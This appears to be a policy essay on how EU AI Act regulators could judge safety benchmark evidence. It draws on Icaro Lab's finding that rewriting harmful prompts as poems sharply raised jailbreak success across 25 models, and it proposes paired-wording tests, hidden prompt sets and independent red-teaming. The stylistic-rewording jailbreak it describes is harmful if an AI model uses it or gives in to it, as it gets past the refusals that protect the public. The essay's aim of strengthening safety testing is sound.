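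The Omnibus notes that codes of practice, which include the Code for general-purpose models, have limited legal effect and "do not grant a presumption of conformity". A company can still cite the Code to show how it meets its duties, but it can't shift the burden of proof by reporting a score. Article 40 would allow a future harmonised standard for these models to provide that presumption.

### Icaro Lab's case against relying on benchmarks

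Bisconti and colleagues at Icaro Lab, who turned AILuminate prompts into poems, argue that static benchmarks "used for compliance" under the Act rely on the assumption that small changes in wording don't matter. Because the poems greatly raised the attack success rate (ASR), they conclude that "benchmark-only evidence may systematically overstate real-world robustness", and that regulators should add stress tests that vary style and storytelling.

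The paper gives no source for its claim that companies use static benchmarks for compliance. It also refers to conformity assessment, which doesn't apply to the general-purpose models it tested. A company might well use a benchmark score as evidence under Article 55, but that Article also requires adversarial testing, so a score on direct prompts alone shouldn't satisfy it.

Bisconti and colleagues also exaggerate their main result when they say that a change of style can reduce refusal rates "by an order of magnitude". On average, the share of safe answers fell from about 92% to 57%, a factor of 1.6, while the share of unsafe answers rose about fivefold. These changes are serious, but a regulator who quoted the larger claim would give companies an easy error to attack.

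Despite these problems, a regulator has good reason to expect that a score on direct prompts will overstate how well a model handles at least some reworded ones. Of the 25 models, 24 gave more unsafe answers when the prompts were in verse. Karne's test with plain indirect wording and *Intent Laundering* both found the same kind of gap. Not every rewording works, however, and average success rates barely moved in the study by Zhou and colleagues.

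"Real-world robustness" is harder to establish because it depends on how often attackers reword their requests. If reworded requests generally worked as well as the poems did, they would double the average model's failure rate once they made up 23% of harmful requests (8.08 / 34.99). This threshold can be much lower for models with the best benchmark scores. Qwen3-Max did well on the original prompts but badly on the poems, and its failure rate would double at less than 6%.

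In their later study of other literary styles, Galisai and colleagues go further and doubt that any provider performs well enough to guarantee compliance with "EU robustness requirements". They don't specify which requirements, but the Act's robustness rule, Article 15, applies to high-risk systems and sets no maximum ASR. An average ASR of about 55% would be embarrassing to defend to a regulator, but it doesn't by itself prove a breach of the Act.

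### A perfect score on 1,200 prompts

If a company tells the AI Office that its model gave no unsafe answers to the 1,200 public AILuminate prompts, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of 3/1,200, or 0.25%, on the model's failure rate. This bound is useful for requests like those in the set, but it doesn't measure how often the model fails on reworded ones.

None of the models in the poetry study did quite this well. Two OpenAI models, GPT-5 nano and gpt-oss-120b, tied for the lowest ASR on the original prompts at 0.82%, or about ten unsafe answers each. With that many prompts, the margin of error puts each model's true rate between about 0.4% and 1.5%. On the poems, GPT-5 nano's ASR was 1.47% and gpt-oss-120b's was 8.94%. A regulator who had only the scores on the original prompts would have had no reason to treat the two models differently.

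The company could have used its 1,200 tests better by taking 600 requests and sending each one in two forms, direct and reworded. If the model gave no unsafe answers at all, the upper bound would be 3/600, or 0.5%, for both forms. The bound on the overall failure rate would then also be 0.5%, whatever the mix:

(1 − w) × 0.5% + w × 0.5% = 0.5%

Here w is the share of harmful requests that attackers reword. Nobody knows w, and with this design nobody has to. By comparison, if all 1,200 prompts were direct and attackers reworded just 10% of their requests, the upper bound would be 0.9 × 0.25% + 0.1 × 100%, or about 10.2%. The company gives up a little precision on direct prompts and gets a bound that is about 20 times tighter. (To be 95% confident that the bounds for both forms hold at once, the figure should be about 0.6%.)

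When a model fails on some prompts, the paired results give a range for its failure rate. For gpt-oss-120b, the rate would be between 0.82% and 8.94% for any mix of plain prompts and poems. This range is more informative than either number alone, but it depends on which rewordings were tested. The same model had an ASR of 55.6% on Icaro Lab's five other styles.

### The case for keeping benchmarks

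Defenders of the Act can reply that it requires more than a benchmark score. Article 9 covers foreseeable misuse and requires providers to conduct regular reviews and learn from data they collect after release. Article 55 explicitly requires adversarial testing. On this view, Icaro Lab is criticising a way of complying that the law doesn't allow.

The reply is right about the text but may be too optimistic about practice. Phrases such as "appropriate level" and "state of the art" leave providers a lot of discretion, which they could easily use to choose a cheap test with a familiar name. Article 55 also requires protocols to be "standardised" and to reflect the "state of the art", which is difficult because a protocol has to stay the same long enough for people to compare results but also change as attacks improve. Galisai and colleagues describe open single-turn benchmarks as the state of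 the art for assessing model safety, although they also criticise them. A company could cite that description to defend a fairly weak evaluation.

Regulators also need tests they can repeat, because the AI Office has to treat competing companies alike and defend its decisions. Under the Omnibus, a company the Office accuses of breaking the rules can see much of the evidence, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel or change a fine. The GAO's covert test shows the problems that unrepeatable evidence can cause, since the prompts are secret and Anthropic said it couldn't verify the findings.

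A fixed set of prompts avoids some of these arguments only if the regulator also fixes the rest of the test. On the same 1,200 public AILuminate prompts, the average share of unsafe answers was 8.08% in the poetry study and 20.11% in MLCommons' draft jailbreak benchmark. The two tests used different models as well as different judges, so the gap isn't due to the judges alone. But Bisconti and colleagues couldn't fully reproduce how MLCommons decides which answers are unsafe. A legal limit of 10% would be meaningless without rules on the judge, the number of tries and whether the company's filters are on.

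A bad score on direct prompts is also much better evidence than a good one. If a model helps people who openly ask how to commit a crime, it hardly matters how it responds to requests written as poems. Regulators could sensibly use a benchmark of direct prompts as a cheap first test, as FAR.AI does with its leaderboard, and reserve the more expensive tests for models that pass.

### Better evidence for regulators

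The simplest improvement is to test each request in several wordings. Galisai and colleagues recommend adding evaluations that change the form of a request but keep its harmful aim. A standard could require this without naming any particular style. Each kind of wording would need its own limit, as with China's question banks.

The result also depends on whether the tester counts prompts or requests. Suppose a tester sends 300 requests in four wordings each, 1,200 prompts in all, and 15 requests each get an unsafe answer in one wording. The ASR is 1.25%, but an attacker who tried all four wordings would succeed with 5% of the requests. A regulator worried about persistent attackers should ask for the second figure. It is less precise, because four wordings of one request aren't four independent tests. If no prompt got an unsafe answer, the upper bound would be 1%, not the 0.25% that 1,200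 independent tests would give.

Hidden prompts would make it harder to train a model for the test. Prompts published in a standard can't stay secret, because any company can get a copy. But the standard could specify how to choose, reword and judge the prompts, and leave the tester to produce a new set for each test.

Somebody independent has to hold the hidden test prompts, because a provider that assesses its own system would see them. The Act is weakest here. Notified bodies could keep a shared set, but most of the systems in Annex III never go to one. Article 43 lets the Commission require outside assessment for more of these systems, after considering how well self-assessment is working and whether there are enough notified bodies. For general-purpose models, the AI Office could keep its own set and run it on each major release.

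Independent red-teaming would cover what no prepared set of prompts can, especially attackers who adapt to a model's answers. Recital 114 mentions external testing but allows internal testing instead. A regulator could require external testers for the most capable models and ask them to report how many people took part, how long they had and how many attempts they made. The testers could also repeat each successful attack, say ten times, and report how often it worked, which would make the results easier to defend. It would also help to show whether an outcome was "reproducible", as the new ban on intimate images requires.

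Testing compliance with the ban on child sexual abuse material is legally difficult because a tester who succeeds may have created illegal material. According to the Omnibus, the ban shouldn't prevent legitimate red-teaming, but this depends on a defence in national law. Independent testers may therefore need clear permission before they can check the safeguards.

Monitoring after release could measure the share of harmful requests that attackers disguise, which no benchmark provides. The Commission must publish guidance and a template for monitoring high-risk systems by 2 September 2027. It could use the template to ask providers to take a random sample of conversations, label the harmful requests as direct or disguised, and report how often each kind succeeded. For the systems it supervises, the AI Office can already order a company to keep any data the Office considers necessary, a power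 that outside researchers lack.

Privacy law would limit what providers could keep and share, though they might not need to hand over any conversations if auditors could check the labels on site. Because filters miss many disguised requests, the sample would also have to include conversations that no filter flagged, and people would have to read some of them.
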